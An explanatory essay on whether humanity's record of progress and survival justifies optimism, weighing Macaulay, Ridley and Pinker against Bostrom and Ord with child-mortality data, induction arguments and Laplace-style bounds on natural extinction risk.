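# Past progress as evidence about humanity's future: what historical track records can and cannot show

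## The argument from past progress and the case against it

The track-record argument is that because humanity has survived so far and life has on the whole got better, humanity will probably keep surviving and life will probably keep improving. People usually offer it in reply to pessimism, which in this debate means giving a high probability to lasting decline or catastrophe, not being in a gloomy mood. Thomas Babington Macaulay gave the classic statement of the argument in *Southey's Colloquies on Society* (1830), and its best-known modern defenders still quote him.

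### Macaulay's question

Macaulay, a historian and Whig politician, was reviewing a book by the Poet Laureate, Robert Southey, written as a series of conversations between Southey and the ghost of Sir Thomas More. In it Southey argued that the factory system had reduced workers to servitude, that the English had lived best in the generation before the Reformation, and that the country was by all appearances rushing toward destruction.

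Macaulay answered with figures. He believed that about one in 28 inhabitants of Manchester died each year in the mid-eighteenth century; by his own day it was one in 45. Paupers on parish relief now ate wheat bread, while a sixteenth-century labourer had been glad to get barley. The population had grown tenfold and wealth a hundredfold. He put most weight on length of life, because he found it incredible that people could keep living longer while their bodily condition got worse.

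He attributed this progress to private industry, which he thought creates wealth faster than governments can squander it and repairs whatever invaders destroy. Although the previous forty years had brought an enormous war, unheard-of taxation and a mismanaged currency, he firmly believed that the country was richer than in 1790. He compared setbacks to single waves falling back while the tide comes in.

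Macaulay then turned to the people who had predicted ruin. In 1640 people said that a million pounds a year would beggar the country, and in 1660 that two million would grind it to powder. Later complaints were about the national debt. Jonathan Swift was aghast when it was fifty million pounds, the political writer Junius complained when it had reached 140 million, and the statesmen of 1783 despaired when it had reached 240 million. Yet Macaulay claimed that the country's resources had grown so much since 1783 that they would have paid off that year's debt several times over if the country had not borrowed any more. (It had borrowed a great deal more.) He suspected that people kept making this error because they take the conditions they are used to for the necessary ones, so everybody knows things have improved up to now but nobody expects any improvement in the next generation.

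Hence his question: on what principle should people who see only improvement behind them expect only deterioration ahead?

Before reaching that point, he conceded that he could not "absolutely prove" wrong those who predicted a turning point. He could say only that all their predecessors had spoken with as much apparent reason. He also conceded that nations do go backwards after "violent and terrible calamities", such as those that ruined the Roman empire or desolated Italy around the start of the sixteenth century. Earlier in the review, he had allowed that such calamities might strike mankind again.

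The concession about calamities limits what Macaulay's evidence shows. He knew of no country that was poorer after fifty years of peace and tolerably good government than before them, so he had found a tendency that holds unless something terrible interrupts it. A pessimist can accept the tendency and all the evidence for it, and still ask how probable an interruption is. The pessimist also needs to expect only one sufficiently bad event, not the steady deterioration that the wording of the question implies.

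### The modern argument

The science journalist Matt Ridley opened the first chapter of *The Rational Optimist* (2010) with Macaulay's question. He holds that the average human being lives as well as ever, "Richer, healthier, and kinder, too", and he stood by that sentence when a Hoover Institution interviewer read it back to him. He attributes this progress to exchange. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Rational Optimism*, he describes a self-sufficient peasant who moves to town and takes a job. The peasant now buys what he needs from specialists, and both he and the people he supplies end up better off. Ideas spread in a similar way. In his review of the book, Derry Jones says Ridley's theme is that people overcame the predicted catastrophes of nuclear war, overpopulation and pesticides essentially by sharing ideas.

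The psychologist Steven Pinker (2018), in *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now*, also quotes Macaulay but has far better data. By his figures, world life expectancy has risen from 30 to 71 years since the late eighteenth century, and the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from almost 90 percent to less than 10. Pinker says that nobody can "automatically" extend such trends into the future, but that many of them will probably continue. For example, buildings are unlikely to become more flammable overnight, and poor countries are unlikely to close their new schools just as they begin to benefit from them. He adds that gains support one another, because a richer world can better afford to educate people, treat the sick and protect the environment.

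Neither writer lays the argument out formally. With premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. By most measures of welfare, life has improved for at least two centuries, and humanity has come through every danger it has met.
2. In each generation people gave plausible reasons for thinking that the improvement was about to end, and they were wrong.
3. The improvement has causes, chiefly the growth and exchange of knowledge, and those causes are still at work.
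4. Nobody has identified a difference between our situation and that of earlier generations that makes today's warnings more credible than theirs.
5. Therefore life will probably go on improving, humanity will probably survive, and we may set pessimism aside.

Premise 3 makes the argument more than an extrapolation, because a known cause at least gives a reason to expect a particular pattern to last. The problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, applies to every forecast, including pessimistic ones. Most of the modern dispute is about premise 4. Pinker recognises this and treats climate change, nuclear war and other threats to human existence as possible answers to Macaulay's question, devoting two other chapters to them.

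A popular version of the argument relies almost entirely on survival. OnlySky's *Against doomism* lists disasters that humanity has outlived, including the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and the Cold War. It concludes that there was never a time without existential threats and that betting on doom is never "the smart bet". It grants that today's dangers may be larger than earlier ones, but adds that our ability to respond to them has also grown.

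### The reply from new risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, would dispute that list. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By that standard, both world wars and the great plagues were terrible but survivable. The Black Death, for example, killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast about his book of the same name, and European civilization did not collapse. So most of the catastrophes listed in *Against doomism* were never likely to end humanity.

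Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. He counts the first detonation of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. The nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union then created a much greater one. He also argues that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, a method that is useless against an event that leaves nobody to try again.

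Ord's version of the objection is more exact about where the old record stops being informative. He accepts that humanity's long survival is good evidence about natural risks, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to derive a low upper limit on them in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. But he says this inference works only if the risk has been constant or has varied without a trend we could have expected. He sees good reason to expect anthropogenic risks, the ones people create, to rise, since technological power has grown exponentially while the wisdom to handle it has grown falteringly, if at all. Humanity's survival through two thousand centuries before nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence about its chances in a century that has them.

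In a newspaper essay adapted from his book, Pinker argues that technology has in one respect made this era "uniquely safe", because we can track asteroids and may learn to cool supervolcanoes, while our ancestors could do nothing about either. This is a fair point, but the added safety is small if Ord's estimates are even roughly right. Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in 10,000 and the risk from nuclear war alone at about one in 1,000. Eliminating every natural risk would then offset only a tenth of the risk that nuclear weapons have added. Pinker would answer that such figures only express somebody's confidence, and Ord himself offers his as orders of magnitude. The two men disagree about the size of the new risks, and neither can settle that by pointing to the centuries before those risks existed.

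### Four terms

A few concepts from probability make the disagreement easier to state.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, used as a starting probability for a new case. If a quarter of the restaurants in a town close within a year of opening, a sensible first guess is that a new one has a one in four chance of doing the same. Premise 2 depends on a base rate, the share of past warnings that came to nothing. We cannot calculate that share from Macaulay's list, because he counted only the warnings that failed.

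A *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet, such as the chance that a boiler which has worked for fifteen years breaks down this winter. That chance can rise as the boiler ages, and fifteen winters without a breakdown do not rule this out. Small hazards also add up. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) estimates that civilizations which keep nuclear weapons on high alert face a yearly hazard between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. If the hazard stayed at one in a hundred, the chance of having escaped catastrophe would fall to a half after about 69 years, and at one in a thousand this would take nearly 700 years.

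The *likelihood* of some evidence is the probability of observing it if a given hypothesis is true, and the ratio between two likelihoods measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose a careful driver has a 97 percent chance of getting through a year without a crash, and a reckless driver has an 80 percent chance. One clean year then favours "careful" by only about 1.2 to 1, while ten clean years favour it by about 7 to 1. But if the driver swapped his car for a motorcycle last month, his ten clean years come from a different activity, and the 7 to 1 ratio no longer measures what we want to know. This is roughly Ord's objection to premise 4.

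An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Bostrom illustrates this by contrasting having a car stolen, which the owner can recover from, with dying in a car crash.

### Three claims in one conclusion

The conclusion of the track-record argument contains three claims, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

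The first is that average conditions will keep improving. The trends are direct evidence for this, and the other side mostly accepts them. Ord says that lifespans have more than doubled in two hundred years and that historians are wrong to dismiss such facts as naive. He sees no conflict between the trends and his worries, because if the trends point to a very good future, there is more reason to make sure people survive to reach it.

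The claim that humanity will survive is a separate one, because average literacy and income can rise right up to the year of a catastrophe. These averages do not measure the risk of nuclear war, though literacy and income may affect that risk, for instance if Pinker is right that better-educated societies start fewer wars. The claim also needs a time limit. Pinker says that a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years and that it is hard to insist that humans will be an exception, so he is not claiming that humanity will survive forever. The useful question for him and Ord to debate is whether it will survive the next century or so.

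The third claim, that worry is unwarranted, does not follow from the other two even if both are probably true. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Astronomers have found about 95 percent of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, according to Ord, and none of those is due to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The danger was small before they looked, but the search was still worthwhile. Pinker doesn't hold the third claim without qualification. He calls his position the opposite of complacency and wants people to rank the threats and work on the real ones.

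To decline pessimism here means to set it aside because of the evidence, not to keep one's spirits up. Pinker also argues that talk of doom does harm, for example by making people fatalistic. That may be a good reason to talk differently, but it has no bearing on how probable a catastrophe is, and he concedes as much when he writes that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Someone can also decline pessimism about one claim and keep it about another. Ord, for example, is hopeful about living conditions but thinks there is a substantial risk that the present centuries will end in existential catastrophe.

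## What a trend of improvement lets us predict

The claim about average living conditions has by far the best evidence of the three, so it is the fairest test of what a trend lets us predict. The evidence comes from long statistical series, and the one for child mortality is probably the most impressive.

### Three long series

In 1800, more than two in five newborns died before the age of five. Parrou and Kraus's *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (2026), an analysis for the anti-poverty organisation ONE, reports that the share was nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990, and one in 27 in 2024, the lowest on record. The number of deaths has fallen too, although the world has more than three times as many people as in 1950. Our World in Data's *Almost one billion children have died globally since 1950* reports that annual child deaths fell from 20 million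 in 1950 to 10 million by 2000, and have halved again since.

The early part of this series is less reliable than the recent part. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* (2026) combines Gapminder estimates, which go back to 1800, with United Nations estimates, which start in 1932 and at first cover only some countries. Even now, data are sparse where child mortality is highest. According to figures in UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the twenty countries with the highest rates have 44 percent of under-five deaths but only 11 percent of the data points. Still, the fall from over 40 percent to under 4 percent is too large for any plausible error to explain.

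World life expectancy rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to about 73.8 in 2026, according to the UN data in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). It fell sharply twice in that period, first by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, when famine killed tens of millions of people in China, and again during COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts life expectancy at 73.4 years in 2019, and The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026) gives a low of 71.5 in 2021. The United Nations' separate series has a deeper low of 70.9. Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) reports that the WHO figure was back to 73.3 by 2023, though the number of years people spend in good health was still 0.4 below its 2019 level. Both drops fit Macaulay's view of setbacks as temporary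 interruptions to a longer improvement.

Extreme poverty has a shorter reliable record, which is also harder to interpret. Our World in Data notes that the share of people living in extreme poverty has never fallen as fast as in the past three decades, with a particularly fast fall in China. But the measured share depends on the poverty line. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, which increased its estimate for 2022 from 9 to 10.5 percent of the world's people without anyone becoming poorer.

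Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data, pointed out in 2025 that the global fall in extreme poverty may be nearly over. Most of the people who were extremely poor in 1990 lived in economies that then grew quickly, while most of those who are extremely poor today live in economies that have hardly grown. If each economy keeps growing at its recent rate, the number of extremely poor people will start to rise after 2030. Extrapolating from the past therefore gives continued progress if we extend the world total, but stagnation if we extend each country's own trend and add up the results.

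### Did child deaths rise in 2025?

The decline in child mortality has also slowed, from 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5 percent a year after that, according to UNICEF. UNICEF also found rising death rates among 5-to-24-year-olds in several regions where few people of that age die. The Insider's *Детская смертность перестала снижаться* reports that in some places deaths per thousand children rose between 2000 and 2024, from 30.3 to 37.9 in the Palestinian territories and from 21.5 to 24.2 in Venezuela.

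That article's headline, which means "Child mortality has stopped falling", goes too far. The article compares the UN's figure of 4.9 million deaths for 2024 with 4.8 million for 2023, but the two numbers come from different rounds of estimates. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) says that the rounds are not directly comparable, because each uses new surveys and revised birth figures, and that child deaths are still declining.

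A better-known claim, made by Bill Gates (2025) in the *2025 Goalkeepers Report*, is that 2025 was the first year of this century in which child deaths rose. His foundation, working with the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), projected an increase from 4.6 million deaths in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, mainly because donor countries were cutting health aid. Brooke Nichols, who has made her own estimates of the effect of the cuts and was not involved in this one, thought the method looked sound and the result relatively conservative, according to the public radio station WYSO (2025).

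The rise in child deaths in 2025 was a projection, though it was soon reported as fact. By January 2026, Byers was writing in *Child Deaths Are Rising* (2026) that 4.8 million children had died in 2025. The UN estimates published two months later stop at 2024, and they put that year's deaths about 300,000 higher than IHME did. That gap is larger than the whole rise IHME projected for 2025. In October, Parrou and Kraus described newer projections, which allow for deep aid cuts, as showing the decline barely continuing. I would not draw conclusions from the reported rise in either direction. The slowdown in progress since 2015 is much better established, and it is enough to raise the question of what anyone could have inferred from the faster progress before it.

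### Why a line on a chart is not enough

David Hume set out the general difficulty in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Logic alone cannot justify this inference, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like all the others and poisons us. Experience cannot justify it either, because if we argue that the past will be a good guide since it has been one so far, we assume what we are trying to show. Hume concluded that we make such inferences out of habit, and he continued to make them himself.

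Taken strictly, Hume's problem leaves no forecast justified, whether optimistic or pessimistic. In practice we need to tell better extrapolations from worse ones, and later philosophers help more with that.

Bertrand Russell gave the standard example of a bad prediction from a track record in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On the morning it was killed, the chicken would have been more confident than ever that it would be fed.

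The physicist David Deutsch extends the example in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) by imagining that the farmer starts to bring more food than before. A chicken that thinks the farmer is kind will take this as good news, while a chicken that thinks he is fattening it for slaughter will conclude that it will soon be killed. They have seen the same things but predict differently because they explain them differently, and more days of feeding would not show which explanation is right.

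Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that any set of observations fits many patterns. He invented the word "grue" as an example. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect the emeralds people first examine from 2050 on to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue.

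Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start from. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". In his view, we are right to prefer "green" only because people have long used it in predictions that came true, which he called entrenchment.

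Real trends can have more than one plausible continuation, even without a made-up word like the one behind the forecast of ruin in 2050, which no one would make. A forecaster in 2015 with fifteen years of data showing child mortality falling at 3.9 percent a year might have projected the same rate forward, or expected it to slow once the most easily preventable deaths had been prevented. She could not have determined from her data which would happen. If the fast rate had lasted, about 30 children in every thousand would have died before the age of five in 2024. The actual figure was 37.4, or roughly a million more deaths in that one year.

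Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), explained this sort of failure by distinguishing laws from trends. A law holds always and everywhere, so we can use it to predict whenever its conditions hold. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history, such as the growth of a population over some centuries, and it can change within a decade. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be explained, but he objected to people who treat them like laws and forget that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He thought these people lacked imagination, because they could not picture those conditions changing.

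### Projecting a mechanism

Popper's distinction also suggests an optimist's best reply. We may project a trend that depends on conditions when we know what those conditions are and can check that they still hold. Unlike the chicken, which could not know why it was fed, we can largely do this for child mortality.

Parrou and Kraus list trained help at births, clean water, antibiotics, enough food and vaccines, and credit vaccines alone with saving 154 million lives in fifty years. In some cases we can see the cause and the effect change together. Senegal had 24,000 cases of measles in 2000 and has had only hundreds in the past few years, a drop that Gates attributes to vaccinating more and more children. Rwanda trained 58,000 community health workers, four in every village, and its child mortality has fallen from 184 per thousand in 2000 to 38.

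Comparing countries gives much better evidence about the future of child mortality than the global curve does. In Chad about one child in ten still dies before the age of five, roughly the Norwegian rate of a century ago. Norway has since cut its rate to 2.5 per thousand, and the means it used can prevent or treat most of what kills children in the poorest countries. A forecast that child mortality in Chad can fall a long way therefore does not depend on new discoveries.

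Whether it *will* fall depends on two parts of the mechanism. Measles vaccine protects a child today for the same biological reasons as in 2000, and that part is close to a law. The other part is paying for the vaccine and getting two doses to the child, which depends on budgets, roads, peace and parents' trust. *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (Africanews, 2026) gives figures for both parts. An estimated 72,000 people died of measles in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2000 and the lowest number ever. In the same year, 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks, including 11 that had once been free of the disease.

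Vaccine delivery continued despite the aid cuts. International aid for health fell by 27 percent in 2025, The Insider reports, yet programmes supported by Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, still immunised more than 73 million children that year. According to allAfrica's *9.5m Children Received No Routine Vaccine in 57 Countries in 2025*, the number of children in those countries who received no routine vaccine was 600,000 lower than in 2024, though 4 percent higher than in 2019. So the delivery mechanism is still working, but aid cuts could stop it.

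Forecasts that rest on a mechanism therefore tend to be conditional. Gates estimates that 12 million more children could die by 2045 if health aid falls by 20 percent, and 16 million more if it falls by 30 percent. UNICEF projects 27.3 million deaths of children under five by 2030 if current trends continue, 19.1 million if every country meets the UN's target, and 9.9 million if every country reaches the average level of high-income countries. The difference between the highest and lowest totals depends almost entirely on what people decide to do, which past trends can't show.

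If we know the mechanism behind a trend, we can also predict where it must flatten. Since 2000 the death rate from pneumonia among children under five has fallen by 58 percent, but the rate from premature birth has fallen by only 32 percent. As deaths from infections fall, causes that are harder to prevent account for a larger share of the remaining deaths, so the overall decline slows even if every programme remains as effective as before.

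Life expectancy has a similar limit. A rough calculation suggests that the fall in child mortality since 1950 accounts for about 11 of the 27 years that life expectancy has gained, assuming that children who die before five live for about a year on average. Eliminating all deaths under five would add fewer than three more years. Any large further gain has to come mostly from older people living longer, which will require different treatments for different diseases. The past 75 years of gains are a poor guide to how quickly those treatments will arrive.

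Matt Ridley and Steven Pinker write about much broader progress than vaccination. Ridley attributes progress to exchange, and *The Rational Optimist* describes a case in which exchange failed. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland about ten thousand years ago, and over the following millennia the few thousand people there stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Ridley, following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, thinks the population was too small and isolated to maintain its skills. Archaeologists dispute this, but Ridley deserves credit for a theory that implies how progress could reverse.

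Pinker's mechanism is the use of reason and science to improve people's lives, together with institutions that keep the solutions that work. Something like this very probably lies behind the long fall in child mortality, but I find it hard to use for forecasting. We can look up how many children got a second dose of measles vaccine last year, but there is no comparable figure for how well reason or the exchange of ideas is working, and we can't tell from either theory how much of it we need to keep conditions improving at a given rate. The broad mechanisms make it plausible that people will keep solving many kinds of problems, but a forecast about a particular problem in a particular decade has to rest on narrower ones, such as vaccination.

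Exchange and science spread whatever people find out, including things that are dangerous to know. They can therefore keep producing useful knowledge reliably while the chance of a disaster rises.

### Optimism without extrapolation

Deutsch is an optimist, but he rejects extrapolation altogether. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he reduces his view to two statements, that problems are inevitable and that they are soluble. He argues that only a lack of knowledge can stop us from achieving something the laws of nature allow. When we fail to prevent some evil, it is because we do not yet know enough, and we can learn more. This argument does not depend on how the past two centuries went, and it applied just as well in 1348, when nobody in Europe could do anything about the plague.

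Deutsch also denies that anyone can forecast the long run, because our future depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. If we could predict that knowledge, we would already have it. Popper had used the same argument against historical prophecy. Deutsch uses it against the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilization about an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that civilization will survive.

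I find Deutsch's position more defensible than the extrapolator's, but much weaker than it sounds. A problem can be soluble without anyone solving it in time. Deflecting an asteroid was already soluble in his sense in 1348, but nobody then knew how to do it. Deutsch accepts this, and points out that most societies made hardly any progress and that the bursts of it in ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence soon ended. Gates, in *I'm Still Optimistic About Global Health*, makes the bolder claim that no challenge is greater than the power of people working together to solve it. Deutsch's principle is only a reason to try to solve a problem. Gates's claim would be a reason to expect success, if we knew that it was true of every challenge and that people would work together.

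### Rising averages and a rising chance of ruin

If the optimist is right that incomes and lifespans will keep rising unless there is a catastrophe, what can we infer from the good years about how likely a catastrophe is?

A trend of improvement lets us predict very little. For example, the world has gone about eighty years since the Second World War without a collapse, meaning a catastrophe that would have ended the upward trend for good. If the yearly risk of collapse was zero, the chance of this was 1. If the risk was 0.1 percent a year, the chance was 0.999^80, or about 0.92. Eighty years without a collapse are therefore only 1.08 times as likely under zero risk as under a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability of zero risk at 52 percent.

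Eighty good years are slightly stronger evidence against a hazard of 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through all eighty is then 0.45, so the ratio is 2.2 to 1, which would move the same person from 50 to 69 percent. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 300 years without a collapse, or about 3,000 for a hazard of 0.1 percent. The record is decisive only against very large hazards. If the hazard had been 5 percent a year, the chance of eighty years without a collapse would have been under 2 percent.

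These figures assume a constant hazard, but a rising hazard can be just as hard to detect. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that average income grows by 2 percent a year, while the yearly hazard of collapse starts at 0.01 percent and doubles every ten years. The chance of avoiding collapse for eighty years is about 77 percent. People who do avoid it will be nearly five times as rich as when they started, and every chart of their living standards will slope upward, but their chance of avoiding collapse for the next twenty years will be about 46 percent.

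The charts of past progress are accurate, but an accurate record can fail to show the risk of a rare disaster. A company that sells earthquake insurance and keeps no reserves will accurately report good profits every year until there is an earthquake, and its profits will rise as it sells more policies. To find out how much danger the company is in, one would have to look at its policies and the geology.

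Steady growth would be stronger evidence of a low hazard if the institutions that make a society prosperous also make it safe, because growth would then be more likely in a low-hazard world. If steady growth were twice as likely in a world with no hazard, for instance, the ratio of 1.08 to 1 would become about 2.2 to 1. But nearly all of that evidence would come from the assumed link between prosperity and safety, so an optimist would need separate evidence for the link. Prosperity may also increase the hazard, since richer and more knowledgeable societies can build more destructive weapons.

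Of the three claims, the trend supports only a modest form of the one about living conditions. Where we know what is causing an improvement and can see that the cause is still at work, we can expect the improvement to continue for perhaps a decade or two, as long as people keep paying for it and no disaster interrupts it. The trend gives us no reason to stop worrying about humanity's survival, because it shows little more than that the yearly risk of extinction has not been enormous.

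## What a long record of survival shows about natural risks

Eighty years without a collapse rule out very little, but *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. An asteroid, a volcano or a disease could have killed everyone during that time, and none did. The track-record argument is strongest for natural risks like these. Its strength depends on how much one can infer from an unbroken run of successes, a problem mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century.

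### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose we have watched something n times without seeing it fail, and we know nothing else about it. Its observed failure rate of zero does not show that it cannot fail, just as three safe flights do not show that an aircraft cannot crash. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a better estimate of the chance of failure than zero, which he explained for general readers in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902).

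Laplace assumed that before the first trial the unknown chance of success is equally likely to have any value from zero to one. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being a description of what we believe before we see the evidence. His rule follows from it in a few steps:

1. Draw a random number between zero and one, and let it be the unknown chance of success.
2. Run each trial by drawing another random number. The trial succeeds if this number is smaller than the first one.
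3. All n trials succeed only if the first number is the largest of the n + 1 numbers. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of this is 1/(n + 1).
4. In the same way, the probability that n + 1 trials all succeed is 1/(n + 2).
5. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of one more success after n successes, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of failure is therefore 1/(n + 2).

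Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next trial fails is one in 12 after ten straight successes and one in 1,002 after a thousand. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

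People who quote the rule often leave out that qualification. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows what goes wrong without it. Under the rule, a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year, while an eighty-year-old man has an 81/82 chance. We know this is the wrong way round because people age.

The rule also gives lower odds of long-term survival than most people expect. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, point out that after n successes, the chance that the next n + 1 trials will all succeed is only one half. A species that has lasted 200,000 years would have an even chance of lasting about as long again. The logician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, wrote in 1847 that such figures are only minimums, which other knowledge can raise.

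In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a way to raise the estimated chance of continued success. Before any trials, he gave a probability of one half to the hypothesis that failure never happens. After ten successes, the chance of eleven more then rises from 1/2 to 23/24. This starting assumption makes sense for a mathematical conjecture, which may well be true without exception, but much less sense for a species, because over 99 percent of the species that have ever existed are now extinct. It is therefore unreasonable to start with a probability of one half that humans face no risk of extinction.

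### What the prior contributes

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that a uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If the real record has n trials and no failures, the estimated chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is the one imaginary failure divided by the n real trials plus the two imaginary ones.

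The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight than the uniform prior to chances close to zero or one, and has the effect of adding half a success and half a failure. The chance of failure after n successes is then 0.5/(n + 1), from the general formula in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*. After ten trials this is 4.5 percent, compared with 8.3 percent under the uniform prior. If we treat each of 200,000 years as a trial, the chance of failure next year is about one in 400,000 under the Jeffreys prior and one in 200,000 under the uniform prior. A longer record makes both estimates smaller, but the uniform prior's estimate will always be about twice the other.

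Both priors are less neutral than they look. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that each puts half of its probability on failure rates above 50 percent. They discuss a new contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. The uniform prior puts the next patient's risk at one in 169, or about 0.6 percent, which is four times the known risk of the old agent. Using a prior based on experience with the old agent, they estimated the risk at 0.022 percent.

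The estimate also depends on the length of each trial. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 1/2, which leads Sevilla and Erdil to a formula that does not depend on the unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is 1/(1 + t/T).

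For humanity this problem almost disappears, because the record is so much longer than the period we want to predict. With T at 200,000 years and t at 100, the formula gives a chance of extinction of about one in 2,001. Treating the record as 2,000 trials of a century each gives one in 2,002. Both estimates still include the imaginary failure, however, and using the Jeffreys prior would roughly halve them.

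### From 200,000 years to a bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid having to choose a prior by asking which extinction rates would make humanity's survival so far very surprising.

They assume a constant hazard rate, μ. This is a reasonable approximation, since the fossil records of many kinds of organism fit a constant risk of extinction well. With a yearly risk of μ, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − μ)^t, as in the eighty-year example. For small μ, this is almost exactly e^(−μt), which is the likelihood of the rate μ given that humanity has survived for t years.

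Suppose natural hazards had always posed an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent a century. Over 200,000 years, μt would be 20, and the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−20), or about two in a billion. If the risk was that high, humanity survived by extraordinary luck.

To turn this into a bound, we choose the lowest likelihood of survival we will accept, say 0.1, and solve for μ. Then e^(−μt) = 0.1, so μt is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.303. Dividing by 200,000 years gives a μ of 0.0000115, or one in 87,000 a year. Survival would have been nearly certain if the true rate were close to zero, so the record favours such a rate over one in 87,000 by about ten to one, and over any higher rate by more.

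Ten to one is decent evidence but far from proof. For near certainty, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a likelihood threshold of one in a million. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing that by 200,000 years gives a bound of roughly one in 14,000 a year.

The bound also depends on when we start counting. The figure of 200,000 years comes from fossils found in Ethiopia. A fossil from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, though its skull may have been more primitive. We could also start when our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals, or when the genus *Homo* first appeared. The same formula gives these bounds on the yearly risk:

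| Start of the record | Length in years | Likelihood of 0.1 | Likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,500 |
| First members of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row gives the most reassuring bound, but also the least secure. The genus *Homo* has survived for over two million years, but several of its species died out, including *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. The record is free of failures only if we count the survival of any human species as a success. For much of that time there were several human species, so the genus could survive the loss of one, but today only ours is left. The bound of one in 870,000 therefore applies to us only if our species is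 about as hard to wipe out as the whole genus was. That may be true, since we live on every continent and number in the billions, but the bound of one in 87,000 does not need this extra assumption.

### Why the bound is not an estimate

The likelihood of surviving t years at a constant yearly extinction rate μ is e^(−μt), which rises as μ falls and is highest when μ is zero. A record of survival can therefore be evidence against high rates but never against low ones. If the yearly risk were one in a million, humanity would have had an 82 percent chance of surviving for 200,000 years. If it were one in a billion, the chance would have been 99.98 percent. Our survival is only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower rate, even though the two rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

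Medical statisticians use a similar bound called the Rule of Three. After n trials without a failure, they take 3/n as the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the results. The 3 is close to the natural logarithm of 20, because they use a likelihood of 0.05, or 1 in 20, as the cutoff. For 200,000 years of survival, the bound is about one in 67,000 per year.

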